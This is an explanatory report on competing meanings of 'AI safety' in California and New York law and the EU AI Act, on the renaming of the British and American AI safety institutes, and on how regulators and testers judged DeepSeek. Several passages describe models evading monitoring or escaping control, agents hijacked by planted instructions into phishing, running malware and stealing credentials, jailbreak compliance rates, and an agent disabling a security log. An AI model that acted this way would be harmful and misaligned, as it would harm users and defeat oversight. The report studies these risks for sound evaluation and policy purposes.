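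SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

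The harm would qualify under the law if a model broke into a hospital's network on its own and 60 patients died, but not if employers used the model to reject thousands of older applicants, however much the applicants lost in wages. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so most of what the Pentagon does with a model falls outside it.

California's threshold for a catastrophe is far higher than the one in military engineering, where a single death can be classed as Catastrophic, and far lower than OpenAI's, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries. An attack that killed 200 people would meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's. The labs write separate documents for their legal duties, which adds paperwork but shows readers which definition applies.

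SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The assistant that showed Tom Dana's medical details caused a personal data breach under European law, but nothing close to a critical safety incident. SB 53 doesn't set a tolerable probability of catastrophe, so developers choose their own thresholds.

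New York's RAISE Act originally used a different standard, "critical harm", which started at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026. That version largely follows California's definitions and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers noticed the mismatch and removed most of it before any company had to comply with both laws.

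California's emergency office receives the incident reports, whereas New York gave that job to its financial regulator, which the National Law Review says is known for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement. Large developers must register with a new office there by January 1, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Gov. Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire only in September, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

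New York's attorney general, Letitia James, enforces the law. When Hochul first signed it in December 2025, it set penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*.

On November 17, 2026, James announced a new team to lead this work, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET). The unit uses "AI safety" much more broadly than the RAISE Act does. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) lists the unit's areas as consumer privacy, cybersecurity, digital scams and online safety. The unit will also help enforce laws on how chatbots respond to suicidal users, chatbot features that could harm children, and intimate images made with AI.

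A broad unit has an advantage when one incident breaks several laws, as when a stolen model also exposes customers' records. But everyday complaints about scams could crowd out work on catastrophic risks, as with a lab's single safety budget. The unit's staffing and choice of cases will be better evidence of what it means by safety in practice than its name.

### Where trouble has appeared

The EU's reasons for amending the AI Act are the best official record of trouble so far. The EU said that late technical standards, late guidance and delays in setting up national authorities had burdened companies more than it expected. People who apply for jobs or loans are also worse off, because they will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection.

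Differing meanings of "safety" may have contributed to the delay. Product standards have traditionally dealt with injury and damage, and the people writing them for the AI Act also had to cover fundamental rights. But the official explanation doesn't mention a dispute over terms, and the missing authorities would still have been missing if everyone had shared a definition of safety. On this evidence, the delay was mostly due to a failure to prepare in time.

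The definition of "safety component" comes closer to a coordination failure. The EU admitted that the original wording was too unclear for providers to tell whether their systems qualified, and that it could make too many systems high-risk. Under the amended Act, a component has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI used only for convenience or efficiency doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger someone. For example, an AI feature that saves a hospital ventilator's battery is exempt only if its failure can't endanger the patient.

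A manufacturer and an assessor could easily have read the old definition differently, and a shared meaning would have resolved the disagreement. But there is no documented harm. The rules for these products had not yet taken effect, so no manufacturer had gone through an unnecessary assessment because of them. Lawmakers appear to have fixed the definition in time, though some companies may have spent money preparing for the old one.

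Duplication was a particular worry for machinery, because the AI Act overlapped with a separate machinery law. The EU decided to put AI-enabled machines mainly under the machinery law and add equivalent AI requirements to it by August 2028. The overlap arose because safety meant much the same thing in both laws, such as preventing a robot arm from crushing someone. When two regulators agree on what safety means, duplication can become more likely because both have reason to do the same check.

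The amendment is also meant to prevent disputes over who is in charge. If a national authority suspects a violation in a system that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months. The explanation lists inconsistent interpretations and divergent enforcement as risks but includes no example of either.

In the United States, by contrast, federal and state officials openly disagree about who has the authority to regulate AI. President Trump issued an executive order in 2025 aimed at stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws, and James has joined other attorneys general in opposing federal limits on state rules. State lawmakers also oppose the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, because it would override their laws. The federal government and New York could adopt the same definition of catastrophic risk and still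 disagree about who may enforce it.

### Are separate rules simply good drafting?

A defender of these laws could argue, as the labs do, that different risks need different experts and tests. A single legal standard for "safe AI" would probably be too vague to enforce. Terms such as "systemic risk" and "catastrophic risk" also follow ISO/IEC's advice to name the specific objective instead of relying on the word "safety".

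This is mostly right, and the EU's experience supports it. The term lawmakers had to fix was "safety component", because its definition relied on another term, "safety function", that was left unexplained. California's definition is narrow, but a company can tell fairly easily that it doesn't cover biased hiring.

Specific terms can still mislead people who know only one part of the law. In the AI Act, "high-risk" describes a system's use or the product it belongs to. A CV-screening tool is high-risk, but a Critical rating from OpenAI for cyberattack ability would not by itself make a frontier model high-risk. If a bank's purchasing officer asked a lab whether its model was "high-risk under the AI Act", the lab could truthfully say no, and the officer could wrongly conclude that the model is harmless.

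Better drafting could prevent that mistake, but it wouldn't help the bank whose staff rank applicants with a general chatbot. Even if the bank and the lab agree completely on what an unfair ranking is, the lab has a commercial reason to rule out high-risk uses in its terms, because it then avoids the work of supporting them. Lawmakers could address this conflict of interest by requiring labs to share known failures with any customer who becomes a provider, whatever the terms say.

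## The renaming of the British and American AI safety institutes

In November 2023, before any of these laws took effect, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a joint declaration about AI at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England. The signatories included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined a year later.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, covers most of the civilian meanings of AI safety but doesn't mention military AI. It begins with AI already in use in housing, employment, health and justice, and lists fairness, bias, privacy and data protection among the issues to address. It then turns to frontier models. The signatories worried about deliberate misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and saw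 potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

Governments gave up little by signing, since each could still classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws. The declaration's joint agenda was also narrower than its opening, focusing on frontier risks and calling for a shared scientific understanding of them, testing tools and a network of researchers.

Fewer governments backed cooperation on testing. *Safety Testing* (2023), a UK government statement from the summit's second day, records that ten countries, the EU and ten companies recognized the importance of cooperating on tests, but China was not among them. The broad word "safety" had helped bring China to the summit, but the testing was mainly a project of the United States and its partners from the start.

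Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute at about the same time. Britain's grew out of a taskforce with £100 million in funding (Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). Its original goal was to "explore all the risks", including social harms, according to eWeek.

### From "safety" to "action" and "impact"

France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit and focused it on economic opportunity. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement, which called for an open, inclusive and ethical approach to AI. Vice President JD Vance criticized "hand-wringing about safety" and argued that restrictions would paralyze a promising technology.

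Kraus sees the summit as part of a wider retreat from AI safety among democracies, and thinks the Trump administration is a major cause but not the only one. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy had already opposed binding EU rules for general-purpose models. France had a promising AI company, Mistral, and one of its co-founders, a former French minister, warned that the cost of complying could kill it. The French and American governments seem to have understood well what safety rules would require, and to have wanted fewer of them.

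India hosted the next summit in February 2026 and named it the AI Impact Summit. That month, specialists at a separate meeting on AI governance discussed what "safety" should cover. *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (Tewari and Hickok, 2026) reports that many participants, particularly from the Global South, thought first of harms people already suffer, such as discrimination and misinformation. One participant complained of a "tyranny of small differences", in which people agree on preventing harm but disagree about which harms to prioritize.

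The remedy proposed at the meeting was to work together on present harms without waiting for agreement on concepts. Star and Griesemer's museum study supports working together without that agreement. But starting with present harms favors one side of the disagreement, because someone who fears an engineered pandemic would start with different work.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

On February 14, 2025, days after the Paris summit, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* attributes the change to a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It gained a criminal misuse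 team, which works with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change". Both statements can be true only if the institute had done little on bias before. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, supported this reading when he said its focus "from the start has been on security", though he had an obvious interest in stressing continuity. If so, the institute's manifest concept of safety, in Haslanger's terms, had been wider than its operative one, and the new name brought the two closer together.

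Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee that his department would handle the work on bias through other programs, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways to reduce discrimination. Developing remedies is different from testing frontier models, so the challenge would not replace any bias tests the institute might otherwise have run.

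In the same letter, Kyle wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious people, and that Britain could not risk ignoring this. The British institute can therefore still study cases that the word "security" might seem to exclude, such as a coding agent that disables a security log without an attacker's involvement.

The word "security" in the new name is also ambiguous. According to Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, experts agree that AI security means protecting models from outside threats such as hacking, stolen data and poisoned training material. Kyle mostly used the word to mean national security and crime. A chatbot that helps a terrorist make a poison is a central concern for his institute, even if nobody has hacked the chatbot.

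In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute interpreted the partnership with the defense laboratory as a sign that the government was turning toward frontier AI for defense and national security. The government said the partnership was meant to assess risks. A defense laboratory can test a model without the armed forces buying it, so the partnership alone is weak evidence for AI Now's interpretation.

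### An American institute with three names

The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He promised that "these standards" would no longer limit innovators, but also that their systems would remain secure to "our national security standards". Carvao (2025) called the language somewhat contradictory.

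The center's new duties included making voluntary agreements with developers and testing for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It was also to assess foreign AI systems, look for hidden backdoors in them, track international competition, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Privacy and workforce skills, which were part of the old institute's mandate, were not among the new duties.

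The old name had become a political liability. Kraus notes that some Republicans thought "AI safety" was often a euphemism for left-wing social policy, and quotes Senator Ted Cruz's attack on "so-called 'safety' standards". But in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and a sign of bipartisan support.

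After the September 2026 order on "super intelligence", the center changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six duties as in June 2025, in nearly the same words, with "SI" in place of "AI". The second renaming therefore changed little besides the name, while the first had also changed the center's official purpose.

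### How much the work changed

| | AI Safety Institute, until June 2025 | CAISI and CAISSI, since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Official scope | From nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills | National security risks, foreign models, competition, foreign regulation |
| Agreements with labs | OpenAI and Anthropic | The same two, renegotiated, plus Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Examples of published work | Draft guidelines, AI agents, a test before release with the British institute | AI agents, testing methods, assessments of Chinese models |
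| Budget for operations | $10 million a year | $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year |

The budget figures come from *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a blog post by the company Granted AI, so they warrant some caution. If they are right, the center's budget stayed the same when it was renamed.

Testing for dangerous capabilities continued and probably grew. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) notes that the center kept testing even though people had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could find out what a model can do, since a refusal from the finished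 product might show only that its filters work.

One project continued under all three of the institute's names. In February 2025, the institute agreed to develop tests with the company Scale AI, and chose chemistry as the subject. The result, released in October 2026, was DualChem, a set of 600 expert-written questions whose answers could help with either legitimate or harmful chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). The developers kept the questions private so that models couldn't learn them in training.

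Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem. The models answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best got about 67%. They usually answered even when they recognized that a question might have a harmful use. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Accurate answers can help poisoners as well as students, so a high score on this test has both benefits and risks.

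The center has also taken on work that has little to do with danger. NIST (2026), a set of slides from March, lists five focus areas for CAISI: the spread of AI through the American economy, foreign adoption of American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The center has also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, evaluate AI tools for government offices.

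On this evidence, the British change was mainly a new name for existing work, along with an official decision not to cover bias. The American change went further because the technical testing continued within an organization that also promotes American AI abroad.

### The reports that stopped

The American center's largest disruption came a year after "safety" was dropped from its name. In April 2026, the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, where he had worked. In June, officials told the center to pause publishing reports on its model reviews while they carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

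The order assigned national security agencies to measure models' cyberattack abilities in secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Participating developers are asked to give the government up to 30 days of access to those models before trusted partners receive them. Officials finished a voluntary testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that they hadn't made it public.

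Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected to the pause. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Budd (2026), he asked the administration to let the center publish its research where possible, saying this would help companies that develop models and tests. By November the center had no permanent leader, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026) reported that it had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) added that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its own offices.

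The center still published some work after the June instruction. NIST's list of its output includes assessments of Chinese models and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks. An American hospital could therefore learn something about a Chinese model's risks from its own government, but might have to rely on the developer's account of an American model's risks.

### What became of the international network

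The United States announced an international network of AI safety institutes in the fall of 2024 and hosted its first meeting in San Francisco. Its members included Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea, Australia, France and the EU. The network has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, a name with neither "safety" nor "security" in it. Under the new name, it has published a list of key practices and open questions for measuring and evaluating AI.

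"Measurement" describes the members' shared activity but not its purpose. Britain can measure a model to prevent crime, and the United States can measure one to compare it with Chinese rivals. The term is close to what ISO/IEC advises, which is to replace "safety" with something more specific, and it should make it easier for members to stay in the network while disagreeing about regulation. However, the name no longer commits anyone to act on a bad result.

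Cooperation on testing has continued in smaller groups. In July 2026, the British and American institutes published a joint test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one part of the test, which used ExploitBench, the benchmark on which GPT-6 Astra later scored 100%. The testers compared Kimi K3's success rate at building attacks with other models' rates and gave a 95% confidence interval for each.

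Confidence intervals matter when a test has few tasks. If a model succeeded on 30 of 50 tasks, its success rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 74%. A second model that succeeded on 25 would have an interval of about 36% to 64%, so the testers couldn't confidently say which was more capable. Two governments can use such a result without agreeing on whether it concerns safety or security, but they need to agree on the tasks, the number of attempts and what counts as success.

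### What the old word was worth

People who regret the change can point to the Bletchley summit, where "safety" was vague enough for Washington and Beijing to sign the same declaration, and for countries worried about discrimination to join those worried about engineered viruses. This fits Wang's account of AI safety as a boundary object. A summit on "AI security" might have sounded to some governments like a meeting of foreign intelligence agencies. Losing the broader term may also matter in a crisis, since Kraus argues that governments without shared institutions and trust would have to improvise under pressure.

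Little of the cooperation that produced test results depended on using the broad word "safety". China never joined the group that agreed at Bletchley to cooperate on testing, and the British and American institutes kept working together after both had dropped "safety" from their names. The clearest loss is political, because governments and campaigners who care most about bias have less reason to see the institutes' work as relevant to their concerns.

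Defenders of the narrower names have a good case in Britain, where a minister said plainly what the institute would leave out and who would do that work instead. In the United States, the new name may have helped the center survive. Axios reported in February 2025 that the old institute could soon face staff cuts, yet the center later signed agreements with three more companies. Its flat budget is also consistent with this explanation, but doesn't show that it would have lost the money under the old name. Even with "standards and innovation" in its name, the center lost its director and its freedom to publish.

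The case meets the first two conditions for a coordination failure because governments negotiated the same declarations and tested some of the same models with different harms in mind. There were also setbacks, including a Paris statement that the United States and Britain declined to sign and fewer public reports on American models. A shared meaning of "AI safety" would probably not have prevented either. The American government objected to restrictions on AI, whatever people called them. The pause in reports arose from what Gizmodo describes as a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public sees. CAISI and the National Security Agency already shared a meaning, since both wanted to know how well a model could carry out cyberattacks, but they still had to settle who was in charge.

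Bias is harder to judge. A British employer might once have assumed that an "AI Safety Institute" had checked whether a frontier model treats job applicants fairly, and so skipped its own check. No case of this is documented, and the new name makes the mistake less likely. But someone still has to test for bias, and Kyle's decision to give the institute other priorities was a choice about resources that a better definition of "safety" would not have changed.

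## DeepSeek under different safety tests

DeepSeek, a company based in Hangzhou, made several of the Chinese models that the American center has assessed. It launched a chatbot app on January 10, 2025, and released R1, the model that made it famous, ten days later. By the end of the month, the app was the most popular free app in both Apple's and Google's stores.

The name "DeepSeek" can refer to the company, its app and website, or its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). DeepSeek publishes the weights, so anyone with powerful enough computers can run the model without the app. In 2025 privacy regulators, military offices and safety testers all judged DeepSeek, but they often examined different things.

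### Where the data went

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was among the first to act. According to its press release *IA*, it asked two DeepSeek companies which personal data they collected, from what sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they stored it on servers in China. An insurer's privacy officer would ask much the same about a claims assistant.

The companies replied on January 29, a day after the request. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), they wrote that they had not entered the Italian market and didn't plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. The Garante found that the app was gone from the stores, but the website still worked and existing users could still log in. It concluded that DeepSeek was serving people in Italy and had to follow the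 GDPR.

The Garante then found several violations. The companies had not answered its main questions. Their privacy policy was only in English and didn't give a lawful basis for each use of data. They had no representative in the EU, and storing the data in China breached the GDPR's security requirements. On January 30 it ordered the companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect, and opened a fuller investigation.

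None of these findings concerned what the chatbot told its users. The Garante also didn't have to show that anyone in China had read an Italian's messages, because a company that can't account for its use of personal data is already violating the GDPR. Because the Garante was enforcing this duty to explain, it could act on two days of correspondence and a look at a website, which a weapons tester would consider very weak evidence of danger.

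South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission traced DeepSeek's user data and found that, between January 15 and February 15, 2025, DeepSeek sent it to three companies in China and one in the United States without asking users or disclosing this in its privacy policy. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports that one of the recipients, a cloud company called Volcano, also received what users typed. Volcano is an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company.

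The commission estimated that the transfers might have affected 1.5 million users. This is probably too high, because it equals the app's daily users (about 50,000) multiplied by 30 days, which would count someone who used the app every day as 30 users.

DeepSeek said the transfers were necessary to improve the service and its security. The commission answered that this didn't require sending entire prompts, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). DeepSeek stopped sending them on April 10, and two weeks later the commission told it to have the prompts already sent to Volcano deleted, which GDN Online calls a "corrective recommendation". New downloads had been on hold since February. According to ABS-CBN's *S. Korea says DeepSeek transferred data to Chinese company without consent*, a commission official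 said that DeepSeek had suspended them voluntarily and had admitted giving too little consideration to Korean law.

The Korean evidence is stronger than the Italian because it shows that private text reached a company users hadn't agreed to share it with. The remedy changed how data was handled but left the model unchanged, so it would have made no difference to R1's answer if a user had asked for help with a weapon on April 9 and again on April 11.

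### The Navy's "ban"

On January 24, 2025, an email told some US Navy personnel not to use DeepSeek "in any capacity" because of "potential security and ethical concerns". TechSpot reports that the email went to fewer than 40 people before others passed it on. News outlets described it as a ban, and TechRadar's *US Navy bans use of DeepSeek “in any capacity”* reported that it covered personal use as well as work.

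Commander Tim Hawkins, a Navy spokesman, told Stars and Stripes (2025) that people had misread the email. It reminded sailors that they were already prohibited from using publicly accessible AI programs, with DeepSeek as "the most recent example". The underlying September 2023 memo warned that AI models save all prompts, so sailors might accidentally release sensitive information by typing it in, and cautioned against operational use without approved security arrangements. The same guidance covered ChatGPT.

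The email raised DeepSeek's Chinese origin, but the Navy had not reported any tests showing that the model was worse than others. Readers would have been wrong to conclude from the Navy's "ban" on DeepSeek that ChatGPT was acceptable.

Other restrictions did single out DeepSeek. The OECD's *Global Ban on AI Chatbot DeepSeek Over Security and Privacy Fears* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists the US Defense Department, Congress, Taiwan and Japan among those that banned its use because the app stores data on Chinese servers. The OECD classified the case as a hazard because the news report behind the entry documented no harm. In February 2025, American senators asked the Pentagon whether it had deleted the app from all its devices and whether staff use had allowed Chinese servers to extract sensitive information, according to the Office of Senator Budd.

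The military and the privacy regulators both worried about where DeepSeek sent user data, but they were protecting different people. DeepSeek could have met some of the regulators' objections by asking every user for permission in clear Italian and Korean. A sailor's permission would not have resolved the Navy's concern, because a sailor has no right to disclose a ship's position.

### What the models would do

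The frontier labs mainly asked whether a model would help someone cause a disaster. Anthropic tests whether models from various developers will give information about biological weapons that is hard to find through Google or in textbooks. Dario Amodei discussed how a DeepSeek model had done in an interview published in *ChinaTalk* on February 5 (Schneider, 2025). Nerdschalk quotes him as saying that it did worse than basically any other model Anthropic had tested and had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever".

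Amodei gave no figures and didn't identify the version. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and in the same interview he argued for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so he had an interest in the result. The absence of refusals is also weak evidence of ability, because a model that answers every question about pathogens but gets the difficult steps wrong may not help a terrorist much.

The US government published a more detailed test on September 30, 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some of its own. Ticong's (2025) *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights locally instead of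 using DeepSeek's online service. The results therefore don't show how DeepSeek handles its users' data.

In one set of tests, CAISI examined agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection like the one a fraudster might try on the insurer's claims assistant. It gave the models tools and tasks in a simulated environment and planted malicious instructions there. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

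A ratio of 12 could mean 60% against 5%, or 1.2% against 0.1%, and the second would worry a buyer much less. Ticong gives absolute rates for one task, in which DeepSeek's R1 tried to send out the codes that protect a user's accounts in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. Even 4% would be alarming in an assistant that reads hundreds of emails from strangers every day.

CAISI also tested attacks by the user, making openly malicious requests with a common technique for getting around refusals. R1-0528 complied with 94% of the requests, and the American models with 8%.

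CAISI also counted how often the models repeated misleading claims that the Chinese Communist Party promotes. Ticong reports that V3.1 did so in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. In the same report, CAISI compared performance and price, and found that GPT-5-mini did similar work for 35% less on average. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the report showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

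That verdict is broad for such varied results. A high price is not a safety risk, and propaganda matters more in a school's history assistant than in a program that sorts invoices. The hijacking figures are the most useful to a buyer, because almost any agent that reads outside material faces this risk.

| Evaluator | What it examined | Harm | Measure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garante, January 2025 | The company and its online service | Unlawful use of personal data | The company's answers, its privacy policy and whether Italians could still log in | An order to stop processing data of people in Italy |
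| South Korea's privacy commission, April 2025 | Data transfers from the app | Sharing data without consent | Which companies received the data and what users had agreed to | DeepSeek stopped sending prompts; the commission told it to remove old ones |
| US Navy, January 2025 | Public AI tools in general | Release of sensitive or classified information | A standing rule | A reminder not to use DeepSeek |
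| Anthropic, by February 2025 | A DeepSeek model | Help with biological weapons | Whether the model gave out hard-to-find information | A public warning from Amodei |
| CAISI, September 2025 | The weights of three models | Hijacking, malicious use and propaganda, along with poor performance and cost | Comparison with four American models | A public warning from Lutnick |

### Moving the model to another server

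Eric Hartford, who makes AI models with few restrictions, argues in an angry essay, *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, that the American evaluation confused different risks. He distinguishes three cases. Prompts typed into DeepSeek's app go to servers in China. If a company runs the weights on its own machines, its prompts can stay there. If it rents the model from another provider, privacy depends on that provider. Hartford accuses the government of blurring these cases by counting downloads of the weights as part of the problem when it warned about national security.

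If the insurer downloads R1-0528 and runs it on a server in Milan, its customers' letters don't go to DeepSeek, so the Garante's objection about storage in China no longer applies. The insurer still needs a lawful basis, correct permissions and a log, as it would with any model.

Hosting the model in Milan doesn't stop the fraudster, though. The assistant still has to read letters from outside, and R1-0528 is as likely as before to follow an instruction hidden in one. If the assistant can also send email, it could forward a customer's file to the fraudster, even though DeepSeek never received any of the data. To prevent this, the insurer would have to limit what the assistant can send or require an employee's approval.

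Dangerous answers can become a bigger problem when the model is downloaded. A company that runs a model as an online service can filter requests and close the accounts of people who misuse it. Nobody can do that to a person who runs a private copy at home, and that person can also remove much of the model's tendency to refuse. The insurer can add filters, but these protect only against misuse by its own users. The slanted political answers also remain in downloaded copies because, as Ticong notes, they appear to come from the weights and not from a filter on DeepSeek's service.

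Hartford is less convincing on these points. The essay attributes R1's weak refusals to a small budget for safety training, which may be true but doesn't help a buyer. It also complains that CAISI didn't compare DeepSeek with other open models, but the comparison included gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI publishes. Hartford does acknowledge that anyone who builds a product on an open model should test it and add safeguards.

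Amodei told Schneider that the question of open weights was mostly "a red herring" and that a model's power mattered far more. On that view, R1's lack of refusals was tolerable only while the model could provide little information that a determined person couldn't find elsewhere.

### DeepSeek's 2026 model

DeepSeek has since become more capable. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had evaluated, though about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026).

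CAISI calculated the eight-month gap with a method from school testing. Each model gets a score for ability and each task a score for difficulty, and the difference between them determines the model's chance of success. The chance is 50% when the scores are equal, and every 200 points of extra ability triple the odds. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI then checked when American models had first reached V4 Pro's level.

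This evaluation covered ability and cost but had no results on hijacking or malicious requests, so a buyer who remembered the 2025 figures couldn't learn from it whether DeepSeek had fixed the problem. CAISI had criticized the older DeepSeek models as expensive, but that finding was already out of date, since V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

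Some of the missing evidence came in July, when CAISI used V4 as a comparison in testing GLM-5.2, a model from another Chinese company. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) describes a better-documented hijacking test, with four harmful tasks and instructions hidden in emails, calendar events or documents. GLM-5.2 appeared harder to hijack than the other open-weight models, including V4. It also answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models, but many more than the American ones. V4 therefore still seems weak at resisting hijacking and at refusing sensitive biology questions, although ranking behind GLM-5.2 doesn't show whether it had improved on R1.

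CAISI tested the American models with the filters their developers add for the public, and the Chinese models without additional filters, as they would be if a buyer hosted them. This is the right comparison for a hospital choosing between an American online service and its own copy of V4. It doesn't show which model is safer when neither has filters, or how DeepSeek's own service would perform. CAISI warns that tests of the online services might give different results, particularly for security and safeguards. The biology test measured whether models answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

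The lack of strong safeguards matters more as models become more capable. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro would solve 32% of a set of difficult hacking exercises, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports a British finding that the gap in cyber ability between open and closed models had narrowed during the year, with V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 as the recent open examples. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned that abilities now found only in closed models might become available without the same safeguards.

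### Borrowed verdicts

Government buyers in the United States drew on other people's findings. In February 2025, Montana's attorney general prohibited DeepSeek on his department's devices to protect police data from breaches and foreign espionage. The Montana Department of Justice (2025) cited the Italian block in support. The Garante was enforcing European privacy rights, which Montanans don't have, but its finding that the data was stored in China was also relevant to Montana's security concerns. But the rule went further than the finding. Any business that wanted to work with the department also "may not use DeepSeek", which could exclude a contractor who runs the weights on an offline computer without sending data to China.

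The Tennessee AI Advisory Council's *DeepSeek AI Security Assessment* (2025) combines findings from all three communities. It covers data storage in China, conflict with the GDPR, restrictions by the Navy and others, weak refusals, biased answers and information about chemical weapons. It also mentions an unprotected DeepSeek database in which researchers from the security company Wiz found more than a million lines of sensitive data, including chat histories. The council recommended that the state keep blocking DeepSeek, also block its variants, and prohibit vendors by contract from using models based on it.

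The council deserves credit for looking beyond its own field. It noticed that a vendor might either send state data to China or build on the weights, but it proposed the same remedy for both. A ban on variants would also cover DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version from Huawei and Zhejiang University. According to Ticong, Huawei says this version blocks nearly all common threats. The tests of R1 don't settle whether the state should trust Huawei.

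The council also repeated two apparent errors. It listed the Navy's action as a ban almost two months after the Navy had explained that it was a reminder about all public AI tools. The Conference Board's *State and Federal Governments Move to Ban DeepSeek on Government Devices* gave businesses the same impression. The second error was in reporting a test by the technology company Cisco, in which R1 failed to block any of the harmful prompts. The council said 14% of the prompts got past OpenAI's GPT-4o, but Cisco had reported 86%. The council seems to have used the share that GPT-4o blocked. Its figures made R1 look about seven times as easy to misuse as GPT-4o, when the real difference was less than a fifth.

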